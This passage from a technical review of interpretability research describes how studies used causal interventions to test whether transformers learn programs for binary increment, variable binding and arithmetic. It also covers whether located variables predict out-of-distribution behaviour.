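| Present tense | Move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Present tense | Move a relative clause | 95.8% |

In one arithmetic case, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Moving a relative clause can require a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, so the model has to do more than reorder the words. All but one of the edit types in the table scored above the overall average of 90.3%, so the types not shown must have scored lower on average.

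The researchers usually edited the vectors of the item itself and of all later tokens. Editing only the item's own vectors was almost enough to replace a word or number, but moving something required editing the later vectors too. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself, but to spread information about structure over many tokens.

Moving an adjective might change only its place in the word order, and nothing grammatical. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits. Moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth place to eighth in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian" and "The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian", but the grammatical roles it moves between are different in each sentence. If only word order mattered, the edit made for one sentence should work on the other.

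With prepositional phrases like these, edits made for the right sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time, while exchanged edits succeeded at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, exchanged edits succeeded up to 61% of the time. The model clearly represents grammatical roles, but in some sentences its code for them seems to overlap with its code for word order.

### Whether the formula could fit anything

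A formula with enough free parameters might imitate any set of vectors, in which case a successful substitution would mean little. However, the number of roles alone can't explain the results. In the list networks, the 729 roles based on neighbours always did worse than the 21 based on position. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a few different lists have identical sets of neighbours. But in the language models' lists of nouns, the 12 roles based on position also beat the 301 based on the preceding word, and there either set is enough to identify every list. The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS's six tasks, because in five of them the best formula also had the most roles.

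A more serious worry is that the formula may have learned a separate vector for every pairing of letter and position. In McCoy and colleagues' unsystematic control networks, each pairing had its own random vector, yet the formula worked well on the pairings used to fit it. High accuracy after substitution could therefore come from a table of pairings, and only the tests on withheld pairings, described earlier, can rule this out.

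The results of those tests depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the formula. For three language models, a formula fitted in the usual way got every sentence with a withheld pairing wrong. When the researchers added a penalty that pushed the formula to use fewer dimensions, it got 86 to 90% right. The penalty changes only the formula, not the network's vectors, so the improvement doesn't mean that the penalty created the structure. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength using one set of withheld pairings and tested the formula on another.

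In arithmetic, the formula got only 43% of problems right in the preliminary test when two pairings were new, even with the penalty. Guessing their order would achieve 50%. Yet edits to numbers succeeded 97.8% of the time. Evidently, an experimenter can control a network's variable without showing that the network encodes the variable's values systematically. The formula may also have had too little to learn from, because the researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each position.

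Several other ways of combining items with roles are special cases of this formula, so even if it passes every test, the results support a family of codes rather than Smolensky's original version in particular.

None of these experiments tested the list networks outside their training range. The test lists were new, but they had the same lengths and letters as the training lists. The withheld pairings were left out only when fitting the formula, and the networks had already trained on them. The edits replaced one letter with another and left the length unchanged. SCAN's "jump" and length splits, by contrast, tested the network itself on inputs outside its training range.

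The formula treats letters as values of variables, as a program would, but it takes the vector for each position from a table of fitted vectors. The table stops at the sixth position and the formula has no rule for producing the next vector, so it makes no prediction for lists longer than six letters.

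## Testing a transformer against a written program

McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to vectors from a trained network. A researcher can instead start with a program that theorists have proved a transformer can run, and check whether a transformer learns it in training. *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) does this for adding one to a binary number. The program comes from work on B-RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer and whose variables are all true or false.

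### Adding one in binary

The network reads a binary number of n digits and a separator, then writes the next number, starting with the leftmost digit. For each position k, the program carries out three operations:

$$B_k = b_k, \qquad C_k = b_{k+1} \wedge \dots \wedge b_n, \qquad Y_k = B_k \oplus C_k$$

The program retrieves the input digit $b_k$ and computes the carry $C_k$, which is 1 if every digit further right is 1. It then combines the two with XOR (exclusive or), which gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The last digit has nothing to its right, so its carry is always 1, which is how the program adds one. Here is how it turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

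| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the number 1000, the carry at position 2 is 0. If an experimenter inserts that carry into a run on 1011, the program predicts that the second output digit will be 0 instead of 1.

Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers separately on numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 digits, using half the numbers for training and half for testing. All the networks got every test number right. The researchers then used DAS to look for each variable at four places in the network, allowing each one only one dimension. These are the IIAs for 16 digits, where chance is 0.5.

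| Variable | Layer 1, attention | Layer 1, feed-forward | Layer 2, attention | Layer 2, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved digit | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Carry | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Output | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

As the program predicts, the best places were attention for retrieving the digit and feed-forward blocks for the two calculations. At 24 digits, the best scores were still at least 0.95.

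### Controls and rival programs

In a network with random weights, all three variables scored about 0.5. When Lu and colleagues replaced XOR in the program with AND or OR, the output's score fell to 0.52 and 0.54, respectively. They also tested the program on a network trained to subtract one. The carry and the output fell to 0.54 and 0.52. The retrieved digit still scored 0.97, as expected, because both tasks need it.

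The score of 0.54 for OR is puzzling. OR and XOR differ only when both inputs are 1, so a network that computes XOR should agree with the OR program in about three cases out of four if all combinations are equally common. With random numbers, it should agree even more often, because the carry is usually 0. The score would make sense only if both inputs were 1 in an unusually large share of the test pairs.

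The AND and OR programs also give wrong answers, so testing outputs would be enough to reject them. Another program is harder to reject because it gives the right answers. It copies every digit before the last 0, changes that 0 to 1, and writes 0s after it. Lu and colleagues didn't test this program, but their results count against it. Swapping the retrieved digit would change the XOR program's output from the last 0 onwards, but not this program's. That stretch averages about two digits in a random 16-digit number, so a network following this program should score about 14/16, or 0.88, on the retrieved digit. The trained networks scored 0.98.

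### Alignment during training

The networks memorised their training numbers long before they could get new ones right, a pattern known as grokking. With 16 digits, they memorised the training set by about step 1,800 but didn't get 99% of new numbers right until about step 18,600. Lu and colleagues refitted the rotation at 500 points during training to see what changed in between.

The lowest of the three IIAs stayed below 0.6 until about step 12,500 and was above 0.95 by step 18,600. The retrieved digit aligned first (around step 14,500), then the carry (16,000) and the output (17,200). The total size of the weights, a common measure of progress in studies of grokking, fell smoothly from about step 5,000, with no jump as the IIAs rose.

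Some of this rise follows from accuracy alone, because IIA depends on the network's outputs, and a network that gets new numbers wrong can't score well on them. The order of the three variables is more informative, because it matches the order in which the program needs them and we couldn't infer it from accuracy on whole numbers.

### Only the trained length

None of the tests used numbers longer than those in training, so the results support the program only at the trained length. The program is written for a fixed number of digits, n, and retrieves a digit by looking back n + 1 places, which is 9 for 8-digit numbers and 17 for 16-digit ones. A network that has learned to look back 9 places would retrieve the wrong digit from a longer number, even if it computed carries correctly. These networks also use learned position codes, and the codes for places beyond the trained length would be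 untrained.

Even at the trained length, the tests contain few long carries. For 24 digits, Lu and colleagues drew 50,000 numbers and tested on half of them. A carry reaches the eighth digit only if the last 16 digits are all 1, which happens once in 65,536 numbers. A network that always copied the first eight digits would probably make no errors on a test set of this size. The swaps could catch such a network, but few numbers have long carries to swap. Only two 24-digit numbers have a carry of 1 at the first position, so every pair that changes the carry there must include one of them.

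Recurrent networks of the same size did badly, although they had succeeded at counting. The LSTMs got 71% of new 8-digit numbers right and 1% of new 24-digit ones. Lu and colleagues explain this with a theorem that a recurrent network needs at least on the order of $2^n$ states to do this task on n-digit numbers. But 24 units that each store one digit have $2^{24}$ states between them, and these LSTMs had 223 units, so the training is a more likely cause. It followed a recipe from research on grokking.

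Other work goes in the opposite direction, from a trained network to a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracted short programs from small transformers that did generalise to longer inputs. This is better evidence of a program that works on inputs longer than those seen in training, although it too comes from small networks trained on formal tasks.

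### Following chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did test their network on inputs of new lengths. Their task uses short programs made of assignments, such as

```
k = 2
p = 7
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w. To answer it, the network has to follow three hops, from w to j, j to k, and k to 2, and ignore p. The real programs had 16 assignments and a query, with one to four hops and several irrelevant chains. Wu and colleagues trained a twelve-layer transformer on 450,000 of them.

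The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. In this phase, the network often answered with the number on the first line, or with the number on the second line if there was one. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. When the answer was on line 1, the network was right more than 90% of the time. In the third phase, accuracy rose to over 99.9% on new programs of the same kind. Five more training runs with different random seeds followed the same pattern.

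The researchers traced how the final network finds an answer by applying interchange interventions to one token and layer at a time. The source program differed from the original only in the number at the start of the relevant chain. When the answer was further down the program, the number passed from one assignment in the chain to the next, mostly in layers 6 to 9. One attention head handled both the second and the third hop, which suggests that the network reuses one operation instead of learning a separate one for each.

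When the answer was on line 1, the first layer usually moved the number directly to the final colon. The network still used this shortcut from early in training, but had learned to override it when it gave the wrong answer. The shortcut for line 2 mattered only early in training.

The network also stores numbers and variable names separately. Swapping 10 dimensions of its state changed the number as predicted in 92.2% of cases, and swapping 26 others changed the variable name in 87.1%. This is close to what we would expect from typed variables.

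A linear probe, however, could recover only about 31% of the variables' values from the end of each line. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the variables it needs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the query comes last and information in this network flows only forwards. How the network processes an assignment therefore can't depend on whether the query will need it. A simpler explanation is that each value stays at its own assignment, so no single position contains all of them.

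### New program shapes

Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of new input. First, they trained a second network without 10% of the pairings of variables and numbers. It did about as well as the original on a test set that included those pairings. This is a fairly mild test of systematic generalisation, since each letter and digit appeared in many other pairings.

They next tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. The network did well if the answer was on line 2 or later. If it was on line 1, where the task looks easiest, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The network failed on these programs because it used a shortcut that was almost always right in training. The shortcut probably finds line 1 by its distance from the end, since this network's position codes represent relative distance.

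Finally, they tested chains of up to 13 hops, after training on chains of at most four. Accuracy stayed high unless the answer was on one of the first two lines. However, the longest chains may be easier than they look. If the programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three other lines, so at most four numbers would appear in the program. Chains of six to eight hops are a better test because they leave more wrong answers to choose from.

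A network that follows one hop per layer can't complete 13 hops in twelve layers, let alone in the four where most of the movement takes place. Four layers would be enough if each one doubled the distance covered, as in the tree algorithm for shuffled objects, because four doublings cover 16 hops. The interventions used chains of up to four hops, so they don't show whether the network does this on longer ones.

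### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models learn arithmetic from general text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four pretrained models as they solved problems such as 226 − 68, and found no single program that does the arithmetic. They kept each number small enough to be a single token, which meant up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta.

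About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce most of the right answers. Many responded to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to even operands, particular digit patterns, or two identical operands. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

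Rules like these can together produce an exact answer even though each is vague. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180 and others favour results that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both rules. If another neuron favours results from 140 to 165, only 158 remains.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by disabling neurons. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. They then chose neurons for each problem according to the rules that should apply to it. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number tied to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

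On average, problems the model got wrong had more neurons for relevant rules than problems it got right, but together these neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. The mistakes therefore didn't come from a lack of relevant rules.

Training also looked different in Pythia, where the rules built up gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or that an exact method was replacing them. However, the analysis began at the first saved version that was good at arithmetic, so an earlier change could have gone unnoticed.

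These experiments show that the neurons matter and have specific effects, but not that the rules are unrelated to each other, which is the part of the claim that conflicts with the model using an algorithm. As in the debate about Othello, a collection of narrow detectors could together carry out one exact procedure.

### Later evidence on arithmetic

Two later studies found more structure. In ordinary column addition, the units, tens and hundreds are separate variables. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate group of neurons for each column. For example, they ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the units group's activity with its activity from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should become 573.

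In Llama 3 8B, such swaps in addition produced exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates for addition and subtraction ranged from 7.5% to 33.5%. When the answer's probabilities shifted, they shifted mostly towards the predicted number, so the columns are partly separate. But the groups were large, covering about 60% of the neurons in a layer of the smaller model. The main tests also avoided carries, the step that links the columns in addition, so three separate lookups would be enough to get the answers right.

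Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue for a single algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, much the same models that Nikankin and colleagues used. They propose that a model represents a number $a$ by its size and its position on several dials:

$$B(a) = \Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

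Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. For 26 + 38, the dial with ten positions starts at 6 and moves 8 positions to 4, so the answer ends in 4. The dial with a hundred positions points to about 64, and it doesn't have to be very accurate because the other dial gives the last digit.

The researchers replaced the model's vector for a number with one built from this formula, and the replacement preserved most of the original vector's effect on the answer. In GPT-J, they also found that the middle layers build the dials for the sum and later layers use them to produce the answer. They couldn't isolate the calculation that turns the dials for $a$ and $b$ into the dials for $a + b$. This step is crucial because it could be one trigonometric rule that works for every number or a collection of neurons that each cover a few cases.

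The two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers reads the dial with two positions, and one that responds to a range could read the dial with a hundred. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the important neurons with values calculated from the dials, GPT-J kept about 75% of its original accuracy. They acknowledge that the dials could be one method among several. The dials explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models'.

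Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code or word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The neurons therefore work across formats, but they could be carrying the finished answer, like the general output channel that Dai and Fan found, so the result doesn't show how the model calculates it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in these models as an open problem.

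### Why some networks match a program

Lu et al. and Wu et al. trained small networks on one exact task and continued long after the networks had found a partial solution. A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else, and an approximate answer already improves its predictions. This difference probably matters, but training on a small exact task isn't enough by itself to make a network learn general rules. Othello also has exact rules, and researchers still found narrow, local rules in Othello-GPT.

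The details of training seem to matter as much. Without weight decay, a penalty that favours small weights, the lowest IIA in the binary task was only 0.53. Wu and colleagues had to redesign their data because networks trained on simpler programs solved them with shortcuts. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained transformers to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. A transformer with few layers can follow only fairly short paths. Training on graphs with paths longer than this encouraged heuristics, and removing those graphs made the networks rely more on the algorithm. Data that a network can't handle exactly may therefore push it towards approximations, and general text contains plenty of it.

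The input format also differs. The binary networks receive each digit separately, while Llama 3 receives 226 as one token and has to learn what its digits are. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time might give different results. Marcus made a related point, that a network's ability to follow a rule depends partly on how its input represents the number.

The contrast may also come partly from the methods. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons, whereas Lu and colleagues used DAS to search for directions across many neurons. When Lu and colleagues swapped individual neurons in their networks, the IIA was only 0.59 to 0.73. Someone who had tested only individual neurons might have concluded that the binary networks had no clear program either. A fairer comparison would be to write out column addition as a program, including its carries, and use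 DAS to search for its variables in a pretrained model.

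## What results inside the training distribution predict about new inputs

Lu and colleagues' binary networks had alignment scores of at least 0.95, but every test number had the same length as the training numbers, so this result doesn't show whether such a score predicts anything about longer ones. Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on new kinds of input. On SCAN, networks that scored nearly perfectly on a random split failed on the "jump" split.

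A description of a network can also fail on new inputs. Researchers often study a simplified version of a network, such as one that keeps only the main directions of variation in its activations. Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested simplified versions of transformers trained on balanced brackets and code completion in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. These versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on systematic splits, where sometimes only the original generalised and sometimes only the simplified version did.

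Suppose one direction in a network's state barely changes on the training strings but matters when brackets nest more deeply. A method that simplifies the network by keeping only the directions that vary most on training data will discard that direction. The simplified network will then behave like the original on strings like those in training, but differently on deeply nested ones.

### Predicting individual answers from a located variable

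Variables located inside a model using familiar data can help predict its behavior on new data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used such variables to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer altered prompts correctly.

In one task, the model reads "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to" and has to output Anna, the name that isn't repeated. Earlier research had found that language models solve this with a position variable, whose value ("first" or "second") determines which name they retrieve. Huang and colleagues located this variable with DAS, using only familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.

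The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable from a new prompt can control the model's answers to familiar prompts.

1. Run the model on the new prompt and note its answer. If it answers "Anna", the position variable should be "first".
2. Copy the part of the state that holds the variable.
3. Insert it into a run on a familiar prompt, such as one about Carla and David in which Carla is repeated. The model normally answers "David".
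4. Check whether the answer changes to "Carla", the first name.
5. Repeat this with other familiar prompts.

The score is the share of the $k$ familiar prompts on which the model gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[\text{answer}_i = \text{predicted answer}_i\big]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable clearly, or that it reached its answer in some other way. The method will probably miss one kind of error. If the model firmly sets the position to "second" when it should be "first", it will give the wrong name, but the swaps will still work perfectly.

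In the second method, value probing, the researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the located part of the state. This needs no swaps. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. The method predicts a correct answer with more confidence if the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.97 than if it gives 0.55.

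Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that ignore causal role. One uses the model's confidence in its output, and the other trains a probe on the state at the last token of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They measured each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The table shows one change for each of the five tasks, with the result on familiar prompts first.

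| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.888 → 0.777 |
| Non-repeated name; Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.804 → 0.611 |
| Country of a city; Japanese template | 90% → 86% | 0.796 → 0.874 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.924 → 0.939 | 0.603 → 0.691 |
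| Multiple choice; distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 | 0.798 → 0.774 |
| Refusing Harry Potter questions; rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 | 0.774 → 0.649 |

The last-token probe was the best of these methods for judging prices on familiar prompts, but it was among the worst after the currency sign changed. The performance of counterfactual simulation dropped much less, while value probing was less consistent. Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes tested and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

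The near-perfect scores on names warrant some caution. Huang and colleagues inferred the position variable from either the prompt or the model's answer. The prompt determines the right answer, so inferring the position from the prompt would build the right answer into the score.

The results for countries avoid this problem and are perhaps the most convincing. Before each question, the researchers gave the model two worked examples about cities in one country, then asked about a city somewhere else. The model was right 89% of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72% of the time with examples from Suriname. One version of the confidence score fell from 0.903 to 0.693 between these two conditions, while counterfactual simulation stayed at about 0.93.

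Probing the right variables doesn't by itself ensure accurate predictions on new inputs. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on the located variables in the price task, its score fell from 0.955 to 0.693 with the new currency sign. Such a probe learns whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on familiar prompts, and that may change when the prompts do. Value probing, which learns only the variable's value, scored 0.777 with the new sign.

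These changes are all fairly mild compared with counting past the training range. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to how the task should be solved, because they don't know exactly what the model saw in training. A new currency sign changes the surroundings of the variable, but the variable still represents the answer to a yes-or-no question about a price. A count of 25 would be a new value of the variable itself. A value probe trained on counts from 1 to 20 has no category for 25, so it would assign 25 to one of the counts it was trained on, possibly with high confidence.

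Both methods also require running the model on the new input. They can flag an answer that is likely to be wrong, but an engineer can't use them to predict how often the model will fail on a new kind of input.

### When the prediction doesn't transfer

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applies the same methods to code. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote solutions to programming problems and then judged them with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers used DAS to find a six-dimensional part of the state that controls this verdict, and tested whether it could predict when the verdict was right. They trained each method on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two.

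| Model | Method | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss | Confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 |
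| gpt-oss | Value probing | 0.713 | 0.646 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe and the two causal methods did equally well in the training language, but the causal methods kept more of their accuracy in a new language. Value probing, one of the causal methods, beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, a small but statistically significant lead. Random six-dimensional subspaces of the state did much worse, so the advantage didn't come merely from using fewer dimensions. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

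Predicting across benchmarks was harder. Campos and colleagues trained the methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and tested them on the practical tasks of BigCodeBench. Both causal methods scored slightly below chance on Qwen3-Coder. They also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

Much of the predictive signal came from recognising hard problems. Among solutions to the same problem, the scores for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts in a new language fell to about 0.62 for all the trained methods. In a further test in the training languages, a probe given only the problem predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's program would be correct about as well as one given both the problem and the program (0.891 and 0.886). A high AUC-ROC therefore doesn't show that a method has detected whether the model carried out the right computation on a particular input.

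IIA did not reliably predict which variables would be useful. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps controlled the verdict with an IIA of 0.91 to 0.95, but value probing on the same dimensions scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than with random dimensions. Earlier layers with an IIA of 0.54 to 0.64 gave better predictions. A swap shows that part of the state controls the verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

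Huang and colleagues found that AUC-ROC on familiar inputs generally rose with IIA until IIA approached 1. They also found that some parts of early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on new inputs. The model probably computes these parts easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### What an average score hides

An IIA of 0.80 could mean that a program roughly matches a network on all inputs, with about one swap in five failing whatever the input. It could also mean that the program matches exactly on some inputs and fails on others. In the second case, a researcher who knew on which inputs the program matches could make much better predictions.

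*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding inputs on which a program matches the network. The method keeps only inputs that the network answers correctly and finds a candidate location for the program's variable in the usual way. It then swaps the values at that location between pairs of inputs, in both directions, and links two inputs if both swaps give the answers the program predicts. A greedy search looks for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Finally, the method trains a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

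Their first example is a small version of GPT-2 trained to compute

$$y = (a \wedge b) \vee c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are comparisons between input tokens, such as "the second token equals the fourth". Each is true half the time. At one place in the network, a variable meant to hold the final answer $y$ had an IIA of about 0.78. The search divided the inputs almost perfectly according to whether $a$ and $b$ were both true.

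The simplest explanation is that this place holds only $c$. If two inputs agree on $a \wedge b$, swapping $c$ has the same effect as swapping $y$. If they disagree, the swap still gives the predicted answer when the source's $c$ is true, because $y$ is then true in any case. It fails when the source's $c$ is false. Since $a \wedge b$ is true for a quarter of inputs, two random inputs disagree on it with probability 3/8, which gives

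$$\text{IIA} = 1 - \frac{3}{8}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{13}{16} \approx 0.81$$

This is close to the measured 0.78, so the apparent noisy copy of the answer was probably a clean copy of one of its parts. Li and colleagues applied the method again and found separate variables for $a \wedge b$ and then for $a$. This supports the formula above over $(a \vee c) \wedge (b \vee c)$, which gives the same output on every input.

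However, a location can score high within a group even if it contains no information. When $a$ and $b$ are both true, $y$ is always true, so a swap between two such inputs should change nothing. The same problem affects a test on Llama-3.1-8B, in which the researchers tried to isolate the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but it was around 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two cities in the same group should leave the answer unchanged, so the 98% mostly shows that the swap did no damage. Li and colleagues also interpret this result as a failure to isolate the language variable.

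Their experiment on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is more informative because the successful group contains several values of the variable. The model read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered questions like "Who filled a cup?" The proposed program finds the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the name from it. Only 24% of input pairs were linked. The successful group was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the program failed for questions about the middle statements. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found the same pattern by examining each position separately.

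A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from the model's activations selected inputs with an IIA of 98%. These new inputs still contained ten statements. The position rule accepts the tenth statement because it comes last, but in a list of fifteen it would no longer be last. Applying the rule to longer lists would first require knowing whether the model depends on distance from the start, distance from the end, or both.

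### Two inputs that always agree

A program can also match a network's output on every familiar input and still misdescribe how the network computes it. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives an example with two inputs that are always equal. In a simple version, a network copies the first input, $x_1$, to an intermediate unit and then to its output, and ignores the second input, $x_2$. A proposed program instead computes the output from $x_2$.

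The post's definition requires the program to match the network when an experimenter changes an intermediate variable. The program meets this requirement because setting the intermediate value to 1 gives an output of 1 in both. It also predicts the right output whenever $x_1 = x_2$. But for the input (0, 1), the program predicts 1 and the network gives 0.

In the plain counting task, the position of T likewise varied with the number of D tokens until Grant and colleagues added filler tokens.

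One commenter on the post argues that no set of tested inputs can rule out such failures, because for any network and any program that matches it on those inputs, one can construct another network that behaves identically on them but differently on a new input. The post's author agrees, and suggests that researchers think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable.

Another reply is that an explanation should come with a condition, in this case $x_1 = x_2$. Networks often learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so an explanation restricted to typical inputs can still be useful. The groups that Li and colleagues found are conditions of this kind. The author accepts that the condition makes the program's predictions correct, but denies that this makes the program a good explanation of the mechanism. That seems right, because the program would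 still be wrong about which input is the cause. An experimenter could discover the error by changing $x_1$ alone, but the changed input would no longer meet the condition.

Changing a network more drastically doesn't always reveal more about it. In a toy experiment with tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, two candidate subcircuits (parts of the network that might explain its behaviour) matched the full network equally well on ordinary, noisy and out-of-distribution inputs. Changing units shared with the full network to other values in their normal range gave one subcircuit a small advantage. Pushing the same units far outside that range removed most of the difference, and most of the other candidates passed too. This is probably because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs, so very different changes have almost the same effect. For example, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(6) is 0.99999.

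The experiment also changed units outside each subcircuit, which shouldn't matter if the subcircuit is a complete explanation. Setting these units to normal values had little effect, but extreme values made both subcircuits fail. The test therefore revealed a weakness in both explanations without showing which was better.

### Generalisation as part of an explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that claims about what a network computes should be tied to how it generalises. They accept a very broad definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if there is a suitable translation between the two. Such a translation lets an experimenter control the network through the algorithm's variables, at least in principle. But Sutter and colleagues showed that if any translation is allowed, almost any network implements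 almost any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues reply that a claim of implementation can be true and still explain very little.

On their account, a good explanation does more than fit a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The task is also usually broader than the examples used to test it.

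They illustrate this with the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects, but now the child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose we explain the child's success by the algorithm that judges whether each pair matches and then compares the two judgements. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the algorithm should still work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the judgement about the second pair was at best about sameness within some limited domain.

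This gives a reason to prefer some translations over others. To handle arrows, the system has to turn them into the same internal judgement that it formed about faces. A translation based on the variables the system ordinarily uses is more likely to predict this than a contrived one fitted to shapes and faces, which gives no reason to expect it. Geiger and colleagues don't claim that a translation based on those variables must be linear.

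They apply similar reasoning to mistakes. Suppose a network almost always follows the algorithm but treats one pair of different faces as the same. A second algorithm with an exception for that pair would match the network perfectly. The original algorithm may still be the better explanation because it is simpler and more useful for predicting other cases. It also lets us say that the network misrepresented the two faces, whereas under the second algorithm the network made no mistake. By this standard, an IIA slightly below 1 isn't necessarily a reason to replace a simple program with a more complicated one.

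Geiger and colleagues cite the results of Huang and colleagues as evidence that finding an algorithm's variables helps to predict behaviour on new inputs. The later results on code make that evidence more mixed, since the advantage appeared in only one of two models and disappeared when the benchmark changed. They don't refute the argument, because a single variable that controls a "Yes" or "No" verdict is far from a full algorithm for judging code.

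Failure on the arrows could also have two causes, because the system might lack a general comparison of the two judgements, or it might have one but fail to judge whether the arrows are the same or different. In a neural network, an experimenter could tell these apart by taking the "same" judgement from a successful run with faces and inserting it into a run with arrows. If the network then answered as the algorithm predicts, the comparison would still work and the failure would come from how the network processes arrows.

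## When an intervention creates a state the network never produces

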